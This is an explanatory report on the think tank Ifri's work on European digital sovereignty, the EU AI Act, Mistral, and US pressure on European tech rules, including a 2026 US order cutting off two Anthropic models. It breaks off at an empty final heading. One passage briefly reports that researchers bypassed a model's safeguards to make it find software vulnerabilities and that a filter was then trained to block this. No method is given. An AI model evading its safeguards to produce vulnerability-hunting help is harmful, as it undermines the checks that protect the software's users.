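# Ifri on European digital sovereignty, the EU AI Act and Europe's AI competitiveness

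## Ifri, its research centres and the European debate on AI

The Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri) is a French think tank for international affairs, based in Paris. Thierry de Montbrial founded it in 1979 and still chairs it. A growing part of its work concerns Europe's dependence on foreign technology. European governments and companies buy most of their advanced chips, cloud services and AI models from the United States and some of their network equipment from China, and a supplier or its government can use that dependence to put pressure on Europe. Ifri's researchers study how dependent Europe is and what it could do about it at a bearable cost.

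Ifri is a non-profit foundation that sets its own research agenda. It has only about thirty permanent research fellows and annual revenues of €8 million. Its readers are mostly officials, executives and other researchers. According to Ifri's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), the institute published more than 140 digital papers in 2025, and its researchers spoke at over twenty hearings in the French parliament and the German Bundestag, on subjects that included AI-driven interference and France's strategic dependencies.

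### The units that work on AI

Much of Ifri's work on AI comes from its Center for Geopolitics of Technology, launched in autumn 2020. The original programme, as described in Ifri's *Center for Geopolitics of Technology*, had four themes: power, sovereignty, governance and society. By 2025 there were six, with European technological sovereignty listed first. At the end of that year the centre had three permanent researchers: Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, the director, who works on AI governance and military AI; Mathilde Velliet, who works on American and Chinese technology policy; and Paul Wohrer, who works on space. Outside authors do much of the writing. Hugo Le Picard, Benjamin Pajot and Tim Rühlig, who between them wrote the centre's 2025 papers on startups, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Huawei, are not on Ifri's staff list. It therefore makes more sense to consider what each author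 argues than to look for an Ifri position.

The Study Committee on Franco-German Relations (Cerfa) predates Ifri, which houses it. The French and West German governments created the committee by agreement in 1954. It mostly follows German politics and defence, but Ifri's *The Study Committee on Franco-German Relations (Cerfa)* also lists competitiveness, industry and economic security among Cerfa's research areas, where its work overlaps with the technology centre's. The quarterly journal *Politique étrangère*, first published in 1936, carried one of Ifri's early articles on the geopolitics of AI.

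Ifri also has a Brussels office, which it describes as an interface between its Paris researchers, the EU institutions and other Brussels think tanks. The office has no known publications or events of its own on AI. The three seminars that Ifri's energy centre held in Brussels in 2025 were on electrification, carbon credits and skills.

### Who pays for the research

Private donors, mainly companies, cover most of Ifri's budget, and the French state adds a subsidy. Ifri puts the private share at over 70 per cent in its annual report, about three-quarters on its research page and 83 per cent in its general presentation. The number of partner companies and organisations has risen from more than 70 in 2024 to more than 90 in 2026.

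Several of Ifri's donors have a direct interest in digital policy. The consultancy and IT services company Capgemini is one of eight "grand donors". The list of donors at the end of 2025 also includes Google, Thales, Orange, Dassault Systèmes and two makers of military AI, Helsing and Comand AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia are not on it, nor is Mistral, the French developer of AI models. Some of the French donors have stakes in French cloud companies that run American software. Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's, and Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. A paper on European cloud rules therefore bears on the income of several donors, whatever it concludes.

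Donors demonstrably get access to Ifri. In 2025 it held seventeen meetings exclusively for them, including a briefing by de Roucy-Rochegonde on the global governance of AI. Donors also speak at its events. A Google scientist took part in a conference on AI and information manipulation in March 2025, and a speaker from Helsing, a new defence AI company, took part in an October seminar on how to bring such companies into the field. A Capgemini executive and Ifri's director gave the welcoming remarks at Ifri's seminar on Europe's place in the geopolitics of data.

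None of this shows that a donor has shaped a conclusion. The donor lists give no amounts, so they don't show whether Google's money matters to the institute. Ifri has safeguards, but they are internal. Its 2018 ethics charter bars it from defending any particular interest, and its board must rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on its independence. That board includes Jean-Paul Agon, the chairman of L'Oréal, which is also a grand donor. All three members of the ethics committee hold other posts at Ifri.

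Ifri's publications do not consistently favour one side. Le Picard's advice to build on Big Tech's resources would suit Google, while an April 2026 study that looks for ways to preserve Europe's digital rules would not. Two papers prove little, though, and it is more useful to ask who would gain from each recommendation. Ifri is perhaps more likely to favour French positions than Google's. Its donors include the French prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the state investment bank Bpifrance, and one of its stated purposes is to promote French strategic thinking abroad. The French government has pressed for European autonomy longer and harder than most other European governments.

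### Three aims under one name

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to decide for itself how people use and govern digital technology on its territory, without others using its dependencies to coerce it. In practice the term covers three aims: making the technology at home, controlling it by law, and being able to keep working if a foreign supplier cuts access. Politicians and think tanks often treat these as one. For example, a conference Ifri held after Donald Trump's re-election grouped less reliance on foreign powers, more innovation at home and new alliances together as technological sovereignty. The aims need different policies, and achieving one may not advance the others.

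Making technology at home brings profits, skills and a say in design, but it does not by itself end dependence. A French company can train a foundation model (a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks) on American chips and sell it through an American cloud service. The model counts as European, yet an export ban on the chips would delay the company's next one.

The EU has usually sought control through law, because any company that wants European customers has to accept European rules. In *Digital Sovereignty*, Velliet (2023) listed privacy, antitrust and data sovereignty, all matters of law, as examples of what Brussels was doing under that name. The weakness of this approach is that other states legislate too. Pannier (2022) points out in *Software Power* that software running in the cloud may fall under the law of the provider's home country, which can oblige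 the provider to hand over its users' data. Such a law is extraterritorial, meaning that a state applies it to people, firms or data outside its own territory. A bank in Frankfurt that uses a foreign provider can therefore be subject to both European and foreign law.

For a long time, the risk of being cut off from AI models was mostly hypothetical. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. European law had no force here, because the order came from another government and applied to a company on that government's own soil. A second supplier helps in such a case, as does a copy of the software that runs on the customer's own machines, and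 neither has to be European. A hospital that had downloaded a Chinese model to its own servers could have kept using it, though this would have done nothing for European industry.

Velliet told Bloomberg that the order had turned a risk on everyone's mind outside the United States into a reality, and that Mistral stood to gain in the long run as Europe's only large developer of AI models. Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence* page reproduces the remark. Velliet moves quickly from keeping access to models to making them in Europe, an argument that holds only if Mistral's models can replace the ones customers lost.

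### The AI Act and the Draghi report

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, serves the second of these aims, control by law. It is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly, and it covers foreign companies that place AI on the EU market. Most of its duties depend on what a system is used for.

The EU AI Act bans a short list of uses, including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases.

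The AI Act allows high-risk uses of AI under certain conditions. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it is used in a listed sensitive field, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control or the courts. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. Some organisations that use these systems also have duties, such as assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

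Lighter transparency duties apply to other systems. People must be able to know they are dealing with a chatbot, synthetic text, images and sound must carry a machine-readable mark, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Spam filters and video games are subject to almost no obligations.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, and legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared. "General-purpose AI models" is the Act's nearest term for foundation models. Their developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic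 risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses, and €15 million or 3 per cent for developers of general-purpose models.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the original timetable staggered its duties:

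| Date | Duties that were to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including transparency and the listed high-risk fields; Commission powers to fine model developers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products; general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |

The Commission itself reopened part of this calendar in November 2025.

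The Act came into force as the European debate was turning from risk to growth. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (September 2024), Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, largely because it had missed the first digital revolution. He also argued that a fragmented market and heavy regulation kept its young technology companies from growing. He called for simpler rules and an additional €750 to 800 billion of investment a year, some of it funded by common borrowing. A Cerfa paper of June 2026, which appears in Ifri's *European Technological Sovereignty*, estimates that the EU had carried out only about 15 per cent of his recommendations two years on.

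### From digital empires to supplier risk

Ifri's authors were writing about AI and power well before either text. Nicolas Miailhe (2018) proposed the idea of "digital empires" in *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *Politique étrangère*. These empires are alliances between multinational companies and the states that funded the science on which those companies grew. He drew three features of empire from history: power over a wide territory, inequality between the centre and the regions it administers, and a political project that spreads through economic, institutional and ideological influence. He thought AI would strengthen such empires because those with more data, money and computing power pull further ahead, so a technology that many people expected to disperse power could concentrate it. He foresaw American and Chinese dominance, and thought Europe would have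 to choose between investing far more and entering alliances that would amount to "cyber-vassalization".

The forecast of a contest between two powers has held up well, but the analogy with an empire is weaker. Europe writes rules for American companies, whereas an administered region does not normally write rules for the empire's companies. The American state and American firms are also less united than the word "empire" suggests. In June 2026 the state and one company were at odds over who might use the company's models, although this division made no practical difference to European customers who lost access.

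Nocetti (2019) similarly treated AI as a lever of power. Alice Pannier, who headed the technology programme from its launch, published a study in December 2022 on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. She cites estimates that 80 to 96 per cent of the code in commercial software, including proprietary products, is open source. A government worried about foreign suppliers can inspect this code for flaws and use it with more autonomy.

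Pannier points out, however, that volunteers maintain much of the code, including parts on which whole industries rely. The Log4Shell flaw of December 2021 showed the harm that a weakness in one such component can do. Large technology companies have contributed money and staff, and have gained influence over how the projects run. Governments have also become involved, the United States mainly out of concern for cybersecurity, China to gain independence and influence, and Europe in the hope of a "third way". They now want both to secure components that the whole world shares and to develop "sovereign" technology of their own, but heavy state involvement could damage the decentralised way of working that made open source useful. Of the three aims, open source helps most with continuity and much less with domestic production, because the companies best placed to profit from shared code are often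 the American ones already in the lead.

AI was a side topic in that study. It became a central one with the autumn 2024 issue of *Politique étrangère*, *Artificial Intelligence, or The Race for Power*, and a run of papers around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. De Roucy-Rochegonde argued for a worldwide framework of AI governance. She and Adrien Buffard also estimated that AI used under 0.2 per cent of the world's electricity and would probably account for about a fifth of data-centre demand by 2030. In March 2025, Pajot judged DeepSeek's cheap and capable model to be a clever optimisation of known methods. He optimistically concluded that Europe could compete through open innovation without matching American spending on computing power.

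The 2026 papers focus more on conflict. Their subjects include the Trump administration's campaign against digital regulation, defence technology, and a survey of how 22 European countries deal with China as a technological power. The most detailed industrial proposal is still Le Picard's from April 2025, which starts from the view that total technological independence is an illusion.

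## The proposal to back Mistral and specialise in applied AI

Le Picard (2025) reached that view in *European Startups and Generative AI* by examining everything a European startup has to buy or borrow before its product reaches a customer. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code. At almost every layer of the business, he found the same few American companies, which he calls Big Tech: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Le Picard co-founded Clone, a startup that generates images, so he has first-hand experience of the problem, but also an interest in cheap computing and in policies that favour startups like his.

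### Dependence, layer by layer

A leading foundation model cost about $100 million to train in late 2024, and Le Picard cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that the cost would reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 or 2026. Few companies can afford that. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known newcomers, had taken more than $24 billion between them from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Such deals often require the startup to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud.

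The other layers are at least as concentrated. Le Picard's figures are mostly world market shares for 2024:

| Layer | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 68% |
| Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models | Nvidia | 90% |
| Mobile app distribution, excluding China | Apple, Google | 95% |
| Office software | Microsoft, Google | 74% |
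| Advertising, excluding China | Google, Meta, Amazon | 61% |

Le Picard describes the cloud as a double dependency because the big providers run their own models on it and also control what everyone else needs to run theirs. A startup whose product takes off must add capacity quickly, and switching providers is slow and expensive, so it tends to sign up early with one of the giants. Even the free tools come from them. Google developed TensorFlow and Meta developed PyTorch, two standard open-source packages for building AI models.

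He infers that total independence is, in the short term, "neither feasible nor necessarily desirable". The figures establish only that it isn't feasible. He doubts that it is desirable because, he argues, Big Tech helps European startups a lot by giving them free computing credits, maintaining and securing the open-source tools they use, and screening apps for malicious software. He also calls the relationship one of interdependence, since startups make the platforms more valuable. This is true of startups as a group, but a single startup matters very little to Amazon and might not survive without it.

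### One model developer, many applications

Le Picard then looks for the part of the business where Europe could earn most. He cites an estimate that generative AI could add up to $4 trillion a year to the world economy, and argues that most of the gain will come from using AI and not from producing it. Earlier digital technology raised productivity only once companies had changed how they worked and trained their staff. (He puts the $4 trillion at about one and a half times France's GDP. By the GDP figure in his own 2026 article it is closer to 1.2 times, and in any case it is a world total, with no estimate of Europe's share.)

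Le Picard argues that Europe needs only one credible model developer and should make Mistral, which it already has, its continental champion. If every country tried to train its own sovereign model, he argues, Nvidia would benefit most. The company expected to sell nearly $10 billion of GPUs in 2024 to countries with such ambitions. Le Picard does not explain how Europe would make Mistral its champion. He proposes no amount of funding and no public contracts, and he generally prefers tax, regulatory and industrial conditions that attract private money.

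Le Picard would put the effort saved into the layers above the model, starting with development tools. Companies use these to adapt a model, connect it to their own data, monitor it for errors and run it more cheaply. Running a model often accounts for more than 90 per cent of an AI application's operating costs, so a company that makes models run faster, such as the French startup Pruna AI, can help almost everyone. He thinks that skill matters more than capital in this market and that France's mathematicians and engineers give the country an advantage.

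Vertical applications, products built for a single sector, would draw on Europe's experience in industries such as cars, aerospace and biotechnology, and on its knowledge of its own regulations. His clearest example is law. The American company Harvey has raised $200 million for its legal assistant, but common law and civil law differ so much that the French startup Jimini faces little foreign competition for now. However, French and German law also differ, so Jimini would face a similar barrier in Germany.

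Many of these products could run on small models. Le Picard points out that a model that analyses reports of industrial accidents needs no knowledge of medieval literature. A developer can make such a model by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student is cheap to run and can be very good at its one task. But distillation requires access to a teacher model, and that model's owner may object to this use.

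### Cheap computing and scarce capital

Le Picard expects Big Tech's rivalry to keep the cost of all this down. He describes the companies' spending on AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might all do better if they all spent less, but none dares to cut back alone. So they risk building more capacity than they can sell, and compete for customers with lower prices and free credits. European startups can use the cheap capacity to develop their products. The cost of using AI models was already falling about tenfold a year. But Le Picard admits that the credits are designed to create long-term dependence. A startup that finds it hard to leave has little protection if prices later rise.

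The United States has 5.5 times as many technology "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) as Europe, and European startups have on average a sixth as many employees as American ones. Le Picard blames this shortage of large technology companies mainly on Europe itself, not on Big Tech. Europe's venture capital market is small and split along national lines, and because most countries pay pensions out of current contributions, there are few large pension funds to invest in startups. Companies that sell across the continent also have to adapt their products to many languages. Because few European startups grow large, few people gain the experience that would help them build the next one.

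His advice to founders is to develop in Europe and sell early in the United States. He approves of companies that have an American head office and keep their engineers in Europe. This may well be good advice for a founder, but it is awkward as a plan for digital sovereignty, because a company with its head office in the United States has to obey American orders.

### InvestAI and American spending

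The European Commission announced its InvestAI plan in February 2025, aiming to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of this, €50 billion would be public money, including €20 billion for large AI data centres, and €150 billion would come from the private sector. Le Picard compared this with the $320 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend in 2025 alone, up from $230 billion in 2024 and $151 billion in 2023. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of InvestAI's public money in about two months, and the full €200 billion in eight or nine.

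The comparison is imperfect because the four companies build for customers worldwide, including Europeans, and not all of their spending is on AI. InvestAI is also a target for several years, and most of the money has to come from private investors. But no reasonable adjustment would close the gap. Le Picard is clearly right that Europe cannot outspend Big Tech, but that doesn't mean Europe will do well in applications, where the same companies can also spend.

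### DeepSeek and Le Picard's change of emphasis

A month before Le Picard's study, Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, questioned whether a competitive model needed so much money. DeepSeek had divided its R1 model into "expert" sub-models and used only the relevant ones for each query, which saved a lot of computing. Pajot was more cautious about the well-known figure of $6 million for training, which left out data centres, salaries and earlier research. One outside estimate put the necessary investment at $1.6 billion.

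Pajot wanted Europeans to treat AI as a public good, pool their computing power and research, and publish their models for others to build on, whereas Le Picard thought mostly about startups and revenue. Pajot conceded that distillation had so far copied existing models cheaply without producing much better ones, so Europe would still need advanced chips and data centres. He also suggested that cheaper AI might increase total demand for computing, because people would use AI so much more.

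By early 2026 Le Picard had become more ambitious. In *Révolution numérique, chambardement économique*, an article for *Politique étrangère*, Le Picard (2026) described Europe's dependence as systemic and concluded that digital sovereignty requires companies able to compete directly with the American and Chinese giants. A year earlier he had written that Europe's future depended less on competing directly with Big Tech than on finding its own path.

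Some of Le Picard's new evidence also counts against the old strategy. Palantir, an American company, brings together a customer's scattered data so that AI can use it. It makes neither chips nor AI models, but its market value rose from about $44 billion in 2020 to $400 billion at the end of 2025. France's domestic intelligence service turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and renewed the contract ten years later because it had no credible European alternative. Palantir's business is applied AI, the field in which Le Picard had expected Europe to do well. He also worries that Chinese manufacturers now combine software and machinery so effectively that Europe could lose its traditional industries, whose expertise the 2025 plan relied on. He now sees successful European companies moving to the United States as a symptom of decline.

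Le Picard's position has shifted, though he hasn't renounced the earlier one. The 2025 study already called the absence of European companies among the world's technology leaders the real issue, but left it for the medium term. The 2026 article makes remedying that absence the main goal. Le Picard says little about how to do this beyond low-carbon energy, scientific talent and support for European AI companies on an American scale.

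### Eighteen days in June 2026

A few months later, a US government order against Anthropic's two newest models provided a test. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the ban. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

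The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" in a letter dated 26 June. American organisations got it back first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

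Anthropic's competitors were not a safe alternative. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. This is a gap in Le Picard's argument, because competition among American companies can protect a European startup from high prices but not from the US government, which all of those companies have to obey.

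The French AI and Digital Council made the most direct objection to his strategy the same month, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council warns against giving up model development to work only on applications just because foundation models are easy to obtain, and wants European governments to reserve part of their public computing capacity for frontier research. It also expects access to models to become more expensive, because AI companies have heavily subsidised it and are preparing to go public. It adds that Fable 5 slowed down when users tried to distil it, which is a problem for anyone who plans to make small models from large American ones.

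Le Picard can fairly reply that he never proposed abandoning models, since his plan centres on Mistral. The order covered two models that had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone could have built a product on them, and it did not affect older models. A startup that plans for switching models can move its application to another one far faster than a country can train one, and a dozen national models would not have replaced Mythos 5 either.

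This reply works for a short interruption that affects only the newest models. It is weaker for cyber defence, where last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one finds. It would fail if Washington cut off most American models for a year. European companies would then depend on Chinese models and whatever Mistral could offer.

### Mistral since the suspension

Velliet expected the order to help Mistral in the long run, Bergen and Nussbaum reported for Bloomberg in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*. Mistral has grown since. According to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and it now serves over 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and operates in 20 countries. Samsung led the investment. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe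 Fund was one of the co-leaders, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, so the EU has begun to back Mistral much as Le Picard suggested. Nvidia also took part, as did Bpifrance, one of Ifri's donors. The sum is large for Europe, but the four American companies had planned to spend about as much every four days in 2025.

Mistral had started building its own data centres before the order. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, reports that it borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. In October it released Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in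 its own European data centres.

Mistral describes Large 4 as competitive with the best open models in the world and well ahead of any other open model from Europe or the United States. It claims to beat the leading closed models only in some areas, such as locating objects in images. Large 4 is therefore a partial substitute for the models that customers lost in June. Like DeepSeek's model, it uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time (49 billion of a trillion), which supports Pajot's point about efficiency. But it is not the small, specialised kind of model that he and Le Picard had in mind.

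Large 4's main advantage in a crisis is that customers can keep using it. Mistral published the weights, the file of learned parameters, in late October, so a company can run the model on its own machines whatever any government decides. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. This fits Velliet's prediction, although it does not show that the June order brought Mistral its money or its customers. Not every business can run the model itself, because at one byte per parameter the weights fill about a terabyte of memory, which requires a powerful server with many AI chips, probably from Nvidia.

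Mistral no longer quite fits the role that Le Picard gave it. As well as models, it now sells computing power, development tools, and products for banks, factories and public bodies. Public support for Mistral could therefore help it take business from the smaller companies that he wanted to grow around it.

Mistral has been far more specific than Le Picard about the help it wants. Besides simpler digital rules, including a revision of the AI Act, it proposes a four-year work visa for AI specialists that governments would issue within 15 working days. It also wants company documents filed in one EU country to be valid in all the others. Its boldest proposal is for public bodies in strategic sectors to prefer companies under European control whenever there is a suitable European option. This would give Mistral an advantage over its American competitors in part of a public procurement market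 worth €2 trillion a year, but could leave public bodies with worse or more expensive products.

Mistral also wants a tax credit of 20 per cent for businesses that use certified European AI infrastructure, and 30 per cent for small firms. Le Picard advises startups to use cheap American computing while it lasts, but this credit would pay them to buy European. At the 30 per cent rate, a small firm could pay a European provider about 43 per cent more than Amazon charges and be no worse off. The tax credit would not be enough to compete with Amazon's free credits.

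## The AI Act and American pressure on European rules

Mistral has objected to the AI Act since before the EU adopted it and still wants a revision. Researchers at Ifri's technology centre have viewed the law more favourably. In *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, published shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the centre's director, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), called the Act the most successful attempt so far to regulate AI and a possible starting point for worldwide rules.

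### The AI Act as a model

Her case rests on the Act being binding and on the size of the EU market. Most international texts on AI are principles that nobody can enforce, whereas the Act binds foreign companies as well as European ones. She thinks other countries could copy its method of sorting uses by risk. Brazil, China, South Korea and Chile took inspiration in the same way from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission can also update parts of the Act as the technology changes, without a new law.

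She acknowledges that uses the Act neither bans nor lists as high-risk largely escape it, and that military uses escape it entirely because the EU leaves them to national governments. She adds that all member states have to apply the Act in the same way, and that companies will face differing rules if the United States and China take other approaches.

The most original part of her study concerns technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but standards bodies decide what "robust" means in practice. Employees of large technology companies do much of that work, so the law controls those companies less than it appears to. In 2022, Huawei employees headed the Irish and Austrian delegations to the international committee on AI standards, and Microsoft employees headed the British and German ones. An expert told her that Huawei's job description for one such post included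 "countering European legislation".

De Roucy-Rochegonde wants binding international commitments, with ways to check compliance and punish breaches, and a body to coordinate the many existing initiatives. Only seven countries take part in all of them, and 119 take part in none. She considers several models for such a body. A shared research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would free researchers from dependence on large companies, but it could not police anyone. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would collect evidence without giving instructions.

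The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closer, since it promotes civilian uses of a technology and watches for military ones. Governments founded it in 1957, but it could monitor nuclear programmes effectively only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that governments should agree on the rules before creating an agency. She also admits that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology, because private companies hold most of it and it spreads more cheaply than enriched uranium.

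The closest existing agreement to such a treaty is a convention on AI and human rights by the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The United States signed it before Donald Trump returned to office. De Roucy-Rochegonde hoped that the Paris summit would add momentum, but the United States and Britain refused to sign even its joint statement. She does not explain what would persuade the United States to accept inspections and penalties.

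### The Brussels effect

Europe can influence AI elsewhere without a treaty if companies apply its rules abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, an article for *Politique étrangère*, Bradford (2026) expects AI developers to build European requirements into the systems they sell worldwide because they would rather not train a separate model for each market. Foreign governments copied the GDPR, but the AI Act could spread this way even if they don't copy it.

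The mechanism probably works better for some duties than for others. A developer trains a large model once, so a rule that affects training is likely to affect every customer. Anyone in the world can also read a summary of training data that a company publishes for Europe. But a company that sells hiring software can build human oversight into the European version and leave it out elsewhere.

Bradford rejects the idea that technology companies have outgrown governments, since they have to obey the law or leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once hinted that the company might not offer its products in the EU because of the rules, but took it back within days. Bradford does doubt Europe's will. The Brussels effect depends on the EU applying the AI Act, and as she wrote, the EU was revising the Act to help its own companies compete. Companies have little reason to redesign products for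 rules that may change before they take effect. She adds that the United States increasingly uses economic coercion to bring Europeans into line.

### Pressure from Washington

American resistance to European rules predates Trump. In 2023 Velliet described a double standard in Washington, where politicians wanted to curb the power of large technology companies at home while diplomats worked to weaken European attempts to do the same. Many American policymakers called the European measures protectionist, though some members of Congress hoped to learn from them.

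Three years later, Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, argued that the second Trump administration had become far more aggressive and changed its main complaint. The administration now mostly accuses Europe of censorship, and it questions the EU's democratic legitimacy. Its main target is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal content and what they must disclose. It also objects to the AI Act, the GDPR, national taxes on digital services and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms may use their market power.

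Velliet interviewed people in Washington in December 2025 on condition of anonymity. She also used software from Sahar to analyse posts on X from 1 January 2025 to 10 February 2026 in which American officials and legislators, and members of the European Parliament, criticised European digital rules. More than 60 per cent of the American posts mentioned censorship or free speech. In December 2025, when the Commission fined X, their number was four times the monthly average for the rest of the year. Four accounts wrote more than a third of the European posts.

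These figures reflect what politicians chose to say publicly, on a platform whose owner was himself fighting the DSA. They probably understate duller complaints about cost, which companies can make in private. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies met Commission representatives more than once a day on average.

In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries that regulate or tax American technology companies, and in November his commerce secretary told the EU to relax its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Such threats also lead European businesses in unrelated industries to lobby against the measures. When the French parliament considered a higher tax on digital services, members of Congress promised retaliation in a letter. French wine and spirits producers feared that the retaliation would hit them, so they campaigned against the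 tax and attached that letter to their own.

The August threat also covered exports of advanced chips, which matter more for AI because Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's hardware. In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered a rule that could have required its approval for European purchases of AI chips, but apparently suspended the plan in March.

In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the United States. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said he was ready to bar more people. The department had already told its embassies in Europe to lobby against the DSA, propose amendments and look for cases of censorship.

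The most serious and vaguest threat concerns American support for NATO. In September 2024 J. D. Vance, then a candidate for vice-president, suggested that this support should depend on Europe's attitude to free speech. The deputy secretary of state made a similar argument after the EU fined X.

By April 2026 Washington had used measures with little downside for the United States, such as entry bans and lobbying, but had mostly only threatened those that would also hurt American businesses. Threats can still work, and a European diplomat told Velliet that these forms of pressure are effective because Washington combines them and nobody can predict which it will use. The June 2026 order that cut off access to two of Anthropic's models had a different purpose, but it made threats to withhold technology more credible.

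### Fines and concessions

The Commission kept enforcing its rules. It fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million in April 2025 under the DMA, Google €2.95 billion in September over its advertising business, and X €120 million in December under the DSA. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaks the DSA, which weakens the American charge that Europe pursues only American companies.

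But the Commission delayed the fines on Apple and Meta as trade talks were about to begin. A joint trade statement in August 2025 committed the EU to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms operators want and the large platforms oppose. In September the EU's trade commissioner delayed the announcement of Google's fine, against the competition commissioner's advice. In November the Commission proposed to loosen several laws at once, including the GDPR and the AI Act. France dropped its tax increase, and Poland's president vetoed the law that would have implemented the DSA there.

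The delayed fines are the clearest sign of American influence, because trade officials had no other obvious reason to intervene. The Commission still imposed them in the end. Velliet's worldwide figures are less convincing. She reports that developments in digital taxation fell by half in the eight months after Trump issued a memorandum against such taxes in February 2025, compared with the eight months before. Fear of Washington may well explain much of this drop, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

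### Velliet's advice to hold firm

Velliet thinks any concession would damage the EU's credibility. She argues that if Europe relaxes its rules under threat, Europeans will lose confidence in the Commission, companies will not know which rules will last, and foreign governments will conclude that European law is negotiable.

She still wants Europe to keep talking, partly to correct mistakes. The DSA's rules for very large platforms also cover Chinese companies, such as Temu and Shein, and European ones, such as Zalando and Booking. The Commission fined X for a lack of transparency about its blue checkmarks, advertising and data, not for failing to remove posts. European officials have sometimes made this harder to explain. In August 2024 Breton wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, about his duties under the DSA hours before X carried Musk's interview with Trump. American officials still cite the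 letter as proof of censorship.

Velliet sees some room for cooperation on child protection, cybersecurity and online fraud. She also recommends looking beyond the White House. Many American states want to regulate AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against banning them from doing so for ten years. American technology companies might restrain the administration too, since they would lose business if Europeans turned to other suppliers.

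She does not estimate what new tariffs or a restriction on chips would cost Europe, so a government cannot use her study to judge when a rule is no longer worth defending. She does advise companies to identify where they are vulnerable to American pressure, and governments to prepare for interruptions to cloud services. Europe will find it much easier to resist that pressure once they have done so.

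### The European case for a pause

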